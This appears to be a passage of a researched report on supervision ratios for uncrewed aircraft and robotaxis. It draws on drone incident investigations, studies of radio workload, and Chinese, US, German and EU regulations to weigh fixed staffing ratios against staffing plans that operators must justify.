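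This landing is encouraging for cargo planes of a similar size. But it involved only one aircraft, with an airport within reach, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the two pilots were conscious and chose to let the system land. An uncrewed aircraft would not have that backup.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a similar function, the "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a customer's backyard, and landed this way without hurting anyone. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that a year later another Amazon drone hit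 a cable while taking off in a Detroit suburb, struck a garage and became tangled in power lines.

An operator that wants to count automatic landing as a safe fallback state must first show that the aircraft can detect whether it is flying. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones on test flights in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at heights of 217 and 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty readings from laser sensors had led the software to register a landing. The MK30 also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had.

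Accounts agree on the software's role but differ on whether rain confused the sensors. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's stated cause, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

An air taxi prototype crashed in Virginia in 2019 after a similar error. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash found that strong vibration had triggered the system that detects when the aircraft is on the ground. The autopilot then left its automatic landing mode and slowed the rotors.

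A contingency landing also has to work when there is more than one hazard. In February 2025 Amazon tested its contingency landing by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 came to rest on the ground, took off again without a command, and crashed.

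These failures happened in tests, as they should, but they show how much evidence an operator needs. If an automatic landing works 99 times in 100, and 20 aircraft have to use it at the same time, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one fails. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one landing in 1,000 fails, an operator needs about 3,000 landings in a row without a failure. Those landings should include bad weather, obstacles and lost radio links, because landing in calm weather on an empty field is little evidence that the system can land in a storm.

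The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and the two drones in Pendleton suggest they may not be. A faulty software update can affect every aircraft that receives it. If the same error affects all 20 aircraft, the person supervising them has 20 emergencies at once, even if the average failure rate is low.

### Losing the link

An aircraft that loses its link to the remote pilot must fly itself, and it often circles at first. In January 2023, a faulty antenna cut the link to a Tekever AR5 surveillance drone over the English Channel. The drone flew a holding pattern for several minutes until the link returned, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

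A second AR5 circled in February 2025 after its control station at Lydd airport lost power. The AAIB found that disconnecting a laptop from the station's power network had isolated the backup supply. The backup's limited endurance and poorly labelled cables also contributed. The crew set up emergency communications and flew the aircraft back.

In both cases, the fallback worked. But if the Lydd station had been supervising 20 aircraft, the failure of one laptop could have set them all circling. Aircraft supervised by one person tend to share a power supply and a network connection, so raising the ratio also raises the number of aircraft an operator can lose contact with at once. A second control station that doesn't share equipment with the first can reduce this risk.

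Circling is also useful only while the energy lasts. The AR5 can fly for many hours, so it can wait for someone to restore the link. An air taxi with 20 minutes of energy left has to start towards a landing site almost immediately, even if the link is still down.

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, others nearby need to know what it will do. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) collects ideas from a NASA working group that didn't reach a consensus. Its members wanted an aircraft without a link to behave predictably, and thought the safest choice might be to carry on and land at its planned destination. They also warned that a safety case has to allow for large numbers of aircraft losing their links at the same time. The robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan were a hazard even though other drivers could see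 and steer around them.

The operator might phone the controller to explain what an aircraft is about to do. That is simple for one aircraft, but with 20 aircraft in several sectors, the calls would form another queue. Most of them would be unnecessary if the aircraft followed a procedure that controllers already knew. NASA has begun testing such procedures for uncrewed regional cargo planes in computer simulations. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* describes these simulations as a foundation for further checks.

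### Talking to controllers

Routine radio calls may limit how many cargo planes or air taxis one pilot can supervise long before emergencies do. Most larger uncrewed aircraft fly under instrument flight rules, so their pilots have to stay in voice contact with controllers and follow instructions promptly. Most current one-to-many operations avoid this problem by using small drones in airspace where controllers don't normally provide a service.

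Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, estimated how long pilots' calls to controllers take. They used recordings from an experiment in which 12 licensed pilots each supervised 4 or 12 simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls, for example to ask permission to enter an airport's airspace. Each call took about 14 seconds on average, including the controller's reply.

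| Air taxis per pilot | Time spent on calls | Calls that can start at once | Average wait before a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 72% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 45% | 17 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 20% | 56 seconds |

A pilot could handle ten air taxis while staying busy less than 70 percent of the time, but only if the pilot did nothing except talk. The model also omits the time needed to switch attention between aircraft. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, calls kept the pilot busy for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

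The longest waits in the table are probably overestimated, because the formula assumes call lengths vary much more than they did in the recordings. With the recorded variation, the average wait for 12 aircraft would be about half a minute. That is still a problem for an air taxi approaching airspace it needs permission to enter, since it may have to slow down or circle.

The pilots in the original experiment found 12 aircraft close to unmanageable, and some used the wrong call sign or frequency even with four. Replacing voice calls with text messages didn't significantly reduce their workload. Voice produced the fastest responses but also the most errors. Switching to text is therefore unlikely to reduce workload enough, and an operator would need to have fewer conversations.

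Lacher's working group considered letting uncrewed aircraft keep clear of others using onboard sensors and shared flight plans, much as private pilots do by eye in good weather. Controllers could also approve quiet areas near airports in advance. Both ideas depend on technology that regulators haven't yet accepted for this purpose.

Another option is to give each aircraft its own pilot in busy airspace and return it to a shared supervisor afterwards. The group thought one-to-one control might also be the fallback in an emergency. This could be much safer, but it reduces the savings. Suppose a cargo flight takes an hour and needs its own pilot for the first and last ten minutes. With 20 flights spread evenly, six or seven need a dedicated pilot at any moment. Even if one person can supervise all the others, the operator needs eight pilots on duty, a ratio of 1:2.5.

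The group also discussed having one remote pilot for each air traffic sector, who would talk to one controller on one frequency. An operator with 20 aircraft spread over ten sectors would need ten pilots, a ratio of 1:2. With 200 aircraft in the same sectors, the ratio would be 1:20, so the arrangement favours very large operators. It also makes the operator's staffing depend on the controllers, who can split a sector or send an aircraft into one where the operator has no pilot. Hearing the same voice answer for every aircraft might also confuse controllers.

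Both arrangements need frequent handovers between remote pilots. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked experts to talk through scenarios involving such handovers for large cargo aircraft. These discussions can reveal missing steps in a procedure, but they don't measure how often a tired pilot would forget to mention something.

### Other aircraft and the people below

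A car can often avoid a collision by braking, but an aircraft has to turn, climb or descend, and its new path must also be clear. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, notes that the FAA's 2025 proposal would require drones flying beyond their operator's sight to detect and avoid other aircraft. But it found that the FAA had set no specific actions towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

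Uncrewed aircraft have to handle most collision avoidance themselves. A person supervising ten aircraft may be on the radio for one of them when another meets a helicopter, and even a few seconds of delay could be too long. A mine can refuse entry to a vehicle that doesn't report its position, but a drone operator can't keep a small plane out of open airspace. The drone therefore needs sensors that can detect aircraft that don't report their position.

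Cutting the motors is the closest an aircraft can come to an emergency stop, but it can endanger people on the ground because it doesn't control where the aircraft lands. In March 2025, one of 540 drones flying as a swarm in Durham, England, climbed out of its permitted area because its position data was wrong. Its motors cut automatically at 196 metres, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety zone, the AAIB reported.

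In December 2025 an experimental drone lost its link and left its permitted area over Salisbury Plain, a military training ground. According to the AAIB, its flight ended only after confirmation that it was over a safe area. That precaution makes sense for one drone over open land, but over a city there may be no safe area, and a person supervising 20 aircraft in trouble may not have time to check the ground under each.

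The proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight would address part of this risk by limiting exposure. Its permits for lower-risk work, such as parcel delivery, would restrict aircraft weight, fleet size and the population density below. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that the rule wouldn't allow aircraft to carry people, so air taxis couldn't operate under it.

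### How much does planning help?

In some ways, supervising aircraft should be easier than supervising robotaxis. Operators plan each flight before take-off and can check the weather and reserve a place to land. A cargo plane in cruise may meet nothing for an hour, while a robotaxi must handle cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans all day. If the supervisor is busy, the next flight can wait on the ground with little disruption.

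Pausing launches works especially well for delivery drones because their flights are short. Amazon's MK30 serves customers within about 7.5 miles and flies at up to 73 mph, so the longest trip takes roughly six minutes each way at top speed. If the operator pauses launches, most of its drones will be on the ground within 15 minutes. A cargo fleet on two-hour flights would take much longer to land, although its aircraft might also carry larger reserves.

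But someone has to notice the problem and stop the launches. On 1 October 2025 an Amazon drone hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane's operator felt the impact at 9:49 am. A second drone left Amazon's delivery centre at 9:56 and hit the same crane about two minutes later, while the operator was still examining the first strike.

Amazon had checked for obstacles that morning. NTSB Reports (2025), which republishes the investigators' records, puts the rooftop scan at about 6:58. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, before either drone took off, so the plan was already out of date, and the next scan wasn't due until around midday. The crane reached about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet.

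A better supervision ratio might not have prevented the second crash. The record doesn't show how many drones each person was supervising, or when Amazon learned it had lost the first one. A rule that automatically holds every launch on a route where a drone has disappeared, until someone knows why, would be more dependable. The FAA could require this without knowing how many drones one person can watch.

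FLYING reported that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, whose members fly many of the small planes that share low airspace with drones, saw the two crashes as a sign of "a systemic problem". The crashes show that a single obstacle missing from the map can affect every flight on a route, but one obstacle isn't enough to show that Amazon's whole system is unsafe.

Planning also can't remove the aircraft already in the air when conditions change. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) tested how well automation could help operators when unexpected airspace closures forced several drones to change course. There seems to be no detailed public account of a storm catching an entire uncrewed delivery or cargo fleet in flight, so for now much of the evidence has to come from simulations.

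On balance, small delivery drones have the best case for a high ratio of aircraft to supervisors. They make short flights, often away from busy controlled airspace, and carry no passengers. This reduces the harm a crash could cause, but some risk remains because they fly among cables, cranes and people's homes.

Uncrewed cargo planes carry nobody, and their long cruise leaves a supervisor with little to do. The work is harder near airports, where the planes need runways and frequent contact with controllers. A heavy plane can also do far more damage on the ground than a parcel drone. It would be reasonable to let one supervisor oversee many planes in cruise but far fewer during departures and arrivals, if the operator can supply the extra pilots on time.

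The case for having one person supervise many aircraft is weakest for air taxis. They carry passengers through busy city airspace on batteries that may leave little time for a diversion. Robotaxi and metro companies have found that passengers create extra work, and a frightened passenger can't get out of an air taxi during flight. Even if the aircraft handles a diversion perfectly, somebody should be available to tell the passengers what is happening.

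### What each precedent supports

Robotaxis offer the best evidence that a shared pool of remote assistants can answer occasional requests from many vehicles. Delivery drones could use the same arrangement if they detect their own problems and can land safely without an answer. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant relies on the cars being able to stop, so it doesn't show that one person could handle 43 aircraft, even if both ask for help equally often. A drone operator needs a working automatic landing in place of stopping, and also has to account for radio calls that a robotaxi never makes.

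Supervision is much easier when the operator controls the space, as in a mine. Reserved air corridors could bring some of that benefit to aircraft, particularly if every aircraft inside reports its position. But the mining ratio of 25 trucks per controller isn't evidence that similar software would let one controller manage 25 aircraft in open airspace. The crane in Tolleson was much like the unmapped heaps of dirt at Jimblebar, but a mine can require people to report new obstacles and can close the road until they do.

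Vancouver's driverless trains kept safely apart when their control room lost power. Uncrewed aircraft should meet the same standard, so that a control room failure doesn't create immediate danger. The small staff of a metro control room is a poor guide to how many people an aircraft operator needs, because metros also rely on attendants along the line. Aircraft operators also can't copy the metro practice of cutting power to protect people on the track, because cutting an aircraft's power in flight would cause an accident.

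Air traffic control is the most useful precedent for managing demand, because the aircraft it handles can't stop and wait in flight, and neither can uncrewed aircraft. An operator of uncrewed aircraft could limit its own launches the way traffic managers limit departures. EUROCONTROL's task times are a better starting point for estimating workload than a count of aircraft.

An air traffic controller may handle 15 aircraft at once, but this doesn't support a ratio of 1:15 for remote pilots. If the aircraft are airliners with two pilots each, 30 pilots are already flying them. When the controller is busy, those crews can still avoid a storm, follow a collision warning or declare an emergency and divert. A remote pilot with 15 aircraft would have to do whatever part of that work the onboard systems couldn't.

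## Do regulators set a fixed number, and what else can they require?

Some regulators set a fixed number. China's transport ministry wants at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Most other rules limit the ratio indirectly, by requiring a quick response, a staffing plan, a working fallback or a smaller fleet.

| Form of limit | A real rule | What an inspector can check |
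|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Jiangmen, a city in southern China: at least one remote safety officer per three vehicles | The number of people and vehicles |
| Response time | California: robotaxi companies answer first responders within 30 seconds | Phone records |
| Staffing plan | China's transport ministry: operators submit a plan covering staff, risks and emergencies | Whether the plan matches what happens on the road |
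| Demonstrated fallback | Germany: a car that loses its connection reaches a safe state by itself | Tests that cut the connection |
| Cap on vehicles | China, April 2026: companies may not add cars to their robotaxi fleets | Vehicle registrations |

### China's one-to-three minimum

China's Ministry of Transport sets a minimum ratio in its *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A fully autonomous taxi may run without a safety officer on board if the operator has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, the city government approves, and the taxi stays in a designated area. Buses must carry a driver or safety officer, and trucks normally must too.

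These officers have a different job from Waymo's remote assistants. They must know the routes and be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, so their work is closer to continuous monitoring with remote driving as a backup. This difference may explain much of the gap between China's 1:3 ratio and Waymo's 1:43, which an investment newsletter quoted by Human Progress treats as a measure of how far ahead Waymo is.

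The same newsletter attributes the Chinese minimum partly to worries about traffic safety and partly to fear that millions of taxi drivers would lose their jobs. If it is right about the second motive, 1:3 is a poor estimate of how many cars one person can safely supervise.

The guidelines also don't specify whether officers have to be on duty to count toward the ratio. A company with 300 cars and 100 officers on its payroll could claim a ratio of 1:3, but if each position takes four people to staff around the clock, only 25 officers are at work at a time, a ratio of 1:12. An inspector would need the shift records to enforce the stricter reading.

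The guidelines allow remote supervision only for "fully autonomous" taxis. In the Chinese standard they cite, that means level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. Today's robotaxis are level 4, limited to certain areas and conditions, and the guidelines require them to have a safety officer on board. Companies that run level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel are presumably relying on other permissions, such as cities' own rules for testing and demonstration.

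### Has China relaxed the ratio?

The newsletter quoted by Human Progress says the requirement "has since loosened", but it names no new rule and gives no date. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the trial guidelines in October 2025, it had found no final version.

City rules from autumn 2026 still use the old number. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to China's regulations, gives two examples. Jiangmen's rules, in force since 25 September, require at least one officer per three vehicles and allow the ratio to be adjusted later. Shanghai's, in force since 30 October, are stricter than the ministry's. Level 4 vehicles being tested or demonstrated with nobody on board start with one officer per car, and a company can ask for up to three cars per officer.

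Companies report far higher ratios. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), reports that Pony.ai has gone from 20 cars per remote safety officer to 30, and credits this with helping its cars break even in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. If Pony.ai's whole fleet ran at once, it would need 567 officers on duty with one officer for every three cars, ten times as many as with one for every 30.

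It is unclear how both can be true. Some cities may allow more cars per officer than Shanghai and Jiangmen do, or the companies may be counting different people from those the rules refer to. There is good evidence that practice has loosened, but only weak evidence that the ministry changed its guidelines.

### After Wuhan: a cap on growth

On 14 April 2026, two weeks after Baidu's cars stopped across Wuhan, China's industry, police and transport ministries held a meeting about road tests. They told local authorities to inspect their own oversight and correct any problems, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, described the meeting as a call for regulated and orderly testing. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that by the end of the month China had suspended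 new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding vehicles to their fleets.

Regulators can impose a cap like this quickly, before they know what went wrong. It keeps the number of cars that could fail together from growing during the investigation. But it doesn't make the existing cars safer, and if 100 cars in a fleet have already stopped at once, the same thing can happen again under the cap.

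Some companies may also have broken the cap. In late May, Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported that Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of cars that year and were keeping their expansion targets. Pony.ai's fleet had grown by about 250 in two months. Some of those cars may have joined before the cap began or already held permits, so the figures don't prove that anyone broke it.

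WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued for safety regulation modelled on aviation instead of a blanket crackdown. He has a point, since the pause restricted companies whose cars had not failed. But regulators can only target a fault once they know what it is, and Baidu had still not published the cause in September.

The pause ended before that. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Regulators may have learned the cause privately, but they published no condition for lifting the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether they lifted it because the problem was solved or because the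 industry had waited long enough.

FintecDaily reported that Baidu's service in Wuhan resumed only in outlying districts with simpler roads. Whether Baidu or the authorities chose this limit, it is more useful than a freeze on fleet size, because a car that stops on a quiet suburban road does less harm than one that stops on an elevated ring road.

China has since adopted its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, which takes effect in July 2027. It requires these systems to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. Manufacturers must also keep a safety file for inspectors to review.

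### How quickly must someone respond?

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link and trained remote operators, but did not set a number of cars per operator. A newer state rule sets a 30-second limit for answering phone calls from first responders.

Waymo would have needed few staff to meet that requirement during the San Francisco blackout. City dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline in about five hours. If each had needed five minutes of conversation, the calls would have taken up about half of one person's time. Three people reserved for the hotline could have answered about 99 percent of them within 30 seconds if the calls came independently. They probably came in bursts, so Waymo might have needed a few more people.

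A limit on response time has an advantage over a fixed ratio because the number of staff a company needs depends on how often its cars get into trouble. Regulators can enforce the limit without knowing how the software works.

A company could meet a 30-second answering rule with staff who pick up in time but can do nothing about a car blocking an ambulance. Cruise's staff answered in three seconds, but that figure doesn't show how long the cars then waited for a solution. A better rule would measure the time until the car is out of the way.

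Shanghai's new rules require a company to send staff to the scene within 15 minutes if its driverless car breaks down during a test or demonstration and can't continue. The guide to Chinese regulations also calls this an "on-scene response", so it is slightly unclear whether staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out by then.

If crews must arrive within 15 minutes, the rule is demanding. A crew averaging 20 km/h in city traffic travels 5 km in that time, so it can cover at most about 79 square kilometres. Baidu's service area in Wuhan was about 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily. Meeting Shanghai's standard there would take about 40 crews, however few cars were running, because the number of crews depends on distance, as it does for the attendants on Vancouver's metro. When 100 cars stopped at once, each crew would still have had two or three to reach.

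### Proving the fallback

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, doesn't fix how many cars one person can supervise. It requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes when it can't continue within the rules. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. If the radio connection fails, the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

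Besides setting a ratio, Jiangmen requires vehicles to have redundant systems that can bring them to a safe state after a system failure, a lost connection or a departure from the conditions they can handle. Requiring both is sensible because remote officers cannot help during a connection failure of the kind experts suspected in Wuhan.

Chinese cities mostly accept distance driven as proof. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a company generally has to complete 8,000 km of driverless road tests before its first driverless demonstration. If a car loses its connection once every 10,000 km on average, it has a 45 percent chance of completing the 8,000 km without losing it, and the test would then not show how the car responds to a lost connection.

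Regulators can test a car's fallback by deliberately cutting its connection. An inspector who did this 50 times in a week, on ring roads, in tunnels and beside parked lorries, would learn more about the fallback than from a year of ordinary driving. Some tests should disconnect many cars at once, because testing cars one at a time wouldn't show how 100 cars behave when they all lose the connection together.

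### Where aviation stands in late 2026

The United States still sets a fixed limit of one small drone per person, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The FAA missed its September 2024 deadline to propose a rule meant to allow longer flights, and published the proposal in August 2025, Ryan reported. It sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, and the contents were not public at that point, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026).

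The proposal would mostly replace the fixed limit with a plan that the operator must justify. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified companies could fly drones beyond the operator's sight without a separate waiver for each kind of mission. The number of drones per person would still be decided case by case. Each company's operations supervisor would also be responsible for whether staff have enough training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The FAA would therefore have a named person to hold accountable if a company had too few staff.

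The draft combines this with a cap on fleet size for lower-risk work. Unlike a ratio alone, a fleet cap limits how many drones can need help at the same time. A company with 1,000 drones and 50 supervisors has the same ratio as one with 20 drones and one supervisor, but a faulty software update could bring down far more aircraft at the larger company.

Another part of the proposal doesn't mention workload but would affect it. Piloted aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas, though not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded places. This should leave a drone's supervisor with fewer conflicts to resolve, but the pilot of a small plane may not see a delivery drone in time to give way. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

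Delivery companies have started operating before the rule is in place. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with the kind of certificate charter airlines need. Each company's permissions cover its own aircraft and procedures, so a ratio the FAA accepts for one company is weak evidence of what another could manage.

The European Union also judges riskier flights case by case. Under its 2019 drone regulation, an operator assesses the risks and proposes ways to reduce them, and a national authority decides whether that is enough.

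Air taxis are further behind. The draft US rule excludes passengers, so a company that wants one person to supervise several air taxis will have to get permission another way.

Aviation companies and researchers often quote approved, demonstrated and planned ratios side by side, although they carry very different weight:

| Status | Operation | Aircraft per person | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
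| Approved | Small US drones under the general rule | 1 | More only with a waiver |
| Demonstrated in the field | Assorted robots in DARPA's studies | 100 | The person's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold |
| Demonstrated in simulation | Drones inspecting buildings | 15 | Awareness of the drones was already much worse with 10 than with 5 |
| Demonstrated in simulation | Air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco | 12 | Pilots found it close to unmanageable |
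| Planned | Small regional cargo planes | 5 | A forecast of 0.2 pilots per plane, if all are flying at once |

Of the planned or demonstrated ratios above one vehicle per supervisor, the one for cargo planes is the lowest and probably the most realistic. Before approving a ratio, a regulator needs to know that ordinary staff can manage it in difficult conditions, whereas a demonstration shows only that someone managed it for a while.

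Aviation regulators don't appear to have based any of their limits on robotaxis, mines or railways. Most of the borrowing is from aviation. Senator Markey's office cited aircraft dispatchers as a model for regulating robotaxi assistants, and Han wants robotaxi rules to resemble aviation's. In aviation, people use the comparison with air traffic controllers mainly as a warning, as Lacher did.

### A number or a plan?

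The case for a fixed number is that anyone can check it. An inspector can count the people in a control room, look up how many vehicles are out, and know within minutes whether the company is complying. A staffing plan can be harder to check because it may run to hundreds of pages and rest on a model that only the company understands.

Critics object that a fixed number doesn't change with how well the vehicles drive. If a car needs help 2 percent of the time, an officer with three cars is busy for 6 percent of a shift. Better software would reduce that, but the company would still need just as many officers. The extra staff might not make the cars safer, since people who watched only three cars in the Coventry experiment tended to interfere when nothing was wrong.

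A strict ratio can protect against surges, so their further objection, that a number takes no account of them, is only half true. Suppose 30 cars stop at the same moment and each needs 40 seconds of attention. With ten officers, a ratio of 1:3, no car waits more than 80 seconds. With one officer, a ratio of 1:30, the last car waits more than 19 minutes, although that ratio is nearly as easy to inspect. A strict ratio is an expensive way to prepare for a surge, but it works if the connection holds.

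A staffing plan that a company must justify to its regulator can cover surges at lower cost than a fixed ratio. The company might promise to park its cars when a storm is forecast, or keep trained staff on call in another city, so that it needs fewer on duty at quiet times. Britain's rail regulator takes this approach with unattended trains. It asks for proof of safety but doesn't set a number of trains per controller.

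But a plan is only as reliable as its assumptions, and companies have reasons to choose favourable ones. A regulator that had approved Cruise's staffing on Hampshire and colleagues' figure of one problem every 11,000 miles would have been badly wrong. The American companies wouldn't give Markey their request rates, so outsiders couldn't catch such a mistake.

Supporters of plans can reasonably reply that a senator can only request the data, while a regulator that issues permits can make it a condition of the permit and still keep it from competitors. China's transport ministry already requires operators to submit a safety plan that covers staffing, alongside its 1:3 minimum. Vehicles must also record any remote commands they receive and send key operating data to the authorities in real time. A draft from the city of Tianjin goes further. Before letting companies run commercial pilots, the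 city would assess them on how often people have to make critical interventions.

Regulators may have the data and still not use it well. A city transport department may have nobody who can tell whether a queueing model built by a company's own team is sound. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights had worked in smaller outages, so a regulator reviewing those records before December 2025 could easily have approved the checks.

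Setting a fixed number and requiring evidence work better together than either does alone. Shanghai's rules start a company at 1:1 and let it apply for more cars per operator, so a company that can't or won't provide evidence stays at 1:1. The weakness is that the rules cap the ratio at 1:3, so a company gains little by proving that its cars could operate safely at 1:20.

A regulator can also use a number as a warning threshold, as the FAA does with its alert value for air traffic sectors. It could accept a plan for 1:20 but require the company to stop sending out vehicles whenever more than a set share of its staff are busy, or whenever requests have waited longer than a set time. An inspector could check compliance from the company's logs, and the rule would restrict operations as soon as the plan's assumptions failed, without further action by the regulator.
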